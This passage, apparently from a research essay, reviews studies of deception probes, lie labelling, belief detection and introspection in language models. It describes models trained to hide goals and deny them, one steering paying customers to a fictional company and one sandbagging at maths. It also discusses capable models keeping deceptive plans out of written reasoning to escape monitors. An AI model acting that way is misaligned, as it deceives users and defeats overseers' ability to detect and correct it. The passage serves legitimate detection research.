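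Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied what such probes have in common. To train one, they gave Gemma-2-9B the same factual sentences after each of two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't learn whether the sentence was true. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as white lies, forgery and concealment, and for seven kinds of non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking and role-playing.

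Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with each other at between .84 and .97. The probes for behaviour that is not deceptive formed a separate group. Natarajan and colleagues infer that many of the 16 kinds share a few directions of "deceptive intent".

All the probes share a method, in Campbell and Fiske's sense. They use the same sentences, layer and form of instruction, so we should expect some agreement between them. The separate group of control probes shares the method too, which helps show how much of the agreement comes from it. But with correlations this high, a forgery probe and a white-lie probe hardly distinguish forgery from white lies. When the team created test conversations for each kind of deception, the probe designed for that kind was among the best three in only 8 of 16 cases.

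Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of settings. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in how well the probes worked, and the choice of factual sentences for 2.5 per cent. They take this as evidence that the probes detect intent rather than content, but we would expect the same result if the probes detect which instruction the model has received. During training, an instruction to deceive and an intention to deceive always occur together, just as the flag and the prescribed answer did with allies. Jayabahu tested a similar probe on replies that made no claim about the flag and so could not be lies. The probe could still distinguish the two instructions.

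In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, a prompt told the model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive then asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but a probe trained with the standard instructions flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies correctly classified it as honest.

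### Deciding which answers are lies

To test any of these probes, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough such examples. They worry most about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

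Much deceptive behaviour doesn't involve thinking about what others believe. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then run off to play, having learned only that whining opens the door. We could test this by watching the dog when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining regardless, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes. Smith and colleagues recommend similar tests for models, in which researchers change what the model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

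Role-play makes it harder to label a model's answers as honest or dishonest. In one widely used test, a prompt tells the model that it is guarding secret documents and must hide a security breach, and the president asks whether everything is safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that it was, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as if it were writing a story. The test counts this answer as dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing a character who lies, and an author who does that isn't lying.

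A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. In the other test, it readily dropped its roles when they told it to stop role-playing. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen. So a model that says "I am Qwen" after being told so may be sincere, even though it calls itself Gemini elsewhere. A researcher who labels the statement a lie assumes that the model holds the same belief in both conversations.

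Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is an output, so it is an observable that may or may not reflect the process behind the answer. Smith and colleagues warn that more capable models may keep deceptive plans out of their written reasoning to avoid detection. Written reasoning therefore belongs in the network as one fallible sign of deception among others. If researchers label a case as deceptive only when the model writes something like "I will mislead the user", they can't tell a probe that detects deception from one that detects writing about deception.

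### Establishing the belief separately

One way around some of these difficulties is to leave intentions aside and look for statements that the model believes to be false. This still requires some independent evidence of belief. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, count a model as believing a statement if any of three things is true:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement.
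- The model denies the statement under some pressure or incentive, but affirms it when researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
- The model did well in training that it could have done well in only by taking the statement to be true.

Each of these corresponds to part of the belief network. The first two concern evidence and pressure to lie, and the third involves inferring a belief from its contribution to the model's success.

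Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 conversations from a dataset in which half the conversations contained a falsehood. Nearly all the labels came from evidence in the conversation or from well-known facts. They then tested the probes on beliefs that nobody could establish by reading the conversation. In one test, they asked models multiple-choice questions and kept those that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint, presented as an answer key, that pointed to a different answer. For all but the smallest of the Qwen models they tested, the strongest probe distinguished almost perfectly between answers that followed the hint and answers that didn't.

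This is good evidence that the probe detects more than the model's upcoming output, because the probe was trained on quite different conversations and the model had already given its answer. But if a model gives the same answer to a question ten times, that answer is probably correct, so a probe that detected whether an answer is *true* would have done nearly as well as one that detected whether the model believes it.

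Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided this problem by testing eight versions of a model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. When two versions deny having the same goal, one can be lying while the other is telling the truth, and general knowledge can't reveal which one is lying. For five of the eight versions, the probes distinguished false denials from true ones with an AUROC between .904 and .997. For two others, the AUROCs were .81 and .83.

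The eighth version, which was supposed to do badly at mathematics on purpose, reached an AUROC of only .63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this version may not have believed that it had the goal. They tested this explanation, which could otherwise look like a way to excuse the probe's low score by disputing the label. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to .93. This supports their explanation, but the added example also made the task more like the probe's training, in which the conversation usually contained the evidence.

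One version had learned to steer paying business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to behave normally with users of a free service. The probe detected the lie with an AUROC of .997 when the model denied this goal to business customers, but the AUROC was only .75 when it denied the goal to free users, and the probe flagged just 2 per cent of those denials. A theory of belief has to account for this difference. Hollinsworth and colleagues say we might describe the character the model adopts for free users as believing that it has no hidden goal. If so, beliefs may belong to a model in a particular role, and a network of laws for one role may not apply to another.

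A simpler method worked about as well as the probe. After a denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No". Across the eight versions, this comparison had a median AUROC of .913, against .908 for the probe. So for these models, a probe reveals little that we couldn't learn from the probability the model gives to admitting the lie, even when it goes on to deny it.

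The strongest probe is also a small neural network that reads six layers and many tokens at once. Baker and colleagues' example of the eye shows that a powerful enough decoder can extract information that the system has not yet put into usable form. The probe might therefore compute that an answer is a lie from activations that separately represent the question, the answer and the goal. To show that the model has a belief that it uses, researchers would still need to change the pattern of activations and check whether the model's statements and actions change.

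### Asking the model what is in its activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether a model could report a change made to its activations. Lindsey recorded the model's activations while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations for a comparison text to get a pattern for "all caps". In a separate conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, added this pattern, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought, and connected it with loudness or shouting.

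Saying a related word would not have been enough to show introspection. Suppose someone asks a model what it is thinking about and stimulates activations that make it say "love". The model might begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because the stimulation favours that word. Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate, it depends on the state it describes, and this dependence does not run through what the model has already written. The model must also have registered the state as a state of its own before or while reporting it.

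Asking the model whether it noticed an injection helps test the last requirement, because a pattern for "all caps" has no obvious tendency to produce the word "yes". The model reported the injection before the pattern had visibly affected its text, which helps rule out the possibility that it detected the injection by reading its own words. Lindsey admits that the experiments test the last requirement only indirectly.

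Even with the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time, and other models did so less often. The models also added details that nobody could check, such as the thought feeling too intense. The wording of the prompt may have suggested these details.

Lindsey also tested models' reports about their own past intentions. When Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, the model later called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected a pattern for "bread" into the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as its own. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the activations. The belief network requires results of this kind, in which changing a hidden state changes a later judgment that depends on it. But this result concerns a concept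 or an intention, and doesn't show that the model has a belief about bread.

Several groups have since run similar experiments. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that models can detect concepts that researchers injected earlier. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) use prompts that tell the model to expect an injection on half of the trials. A model that always reported an injection would be right half the time, so the evidence is how much more often it reports one on trials with an injection than on trials without.

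*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) includes two further comparisons. In one, the model's first reply in the conversation is the name of the concept, such as "Blood", instead of the usual "Ok". If the model then names that concept, it may have taken the name from the text. In the other, a model reads a transcript of the conversation and judges whether the model in the transcript received an injection. If a reader without access to the activations gave the same answers as the model in the transcript, that model's reports would not be evidence of introspection.

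That paper concludes that the ability does not depend on the content of the injected concept. This fits Lindsey's suggestion that a model may possibly detect only that something in its activations is unusual. If so, "I notice an injected thought" could be a genuine report of an internal state, while "it is about the sea" could be a guess. Researchers who use such reports as evidence should therefore score the two statements separately.
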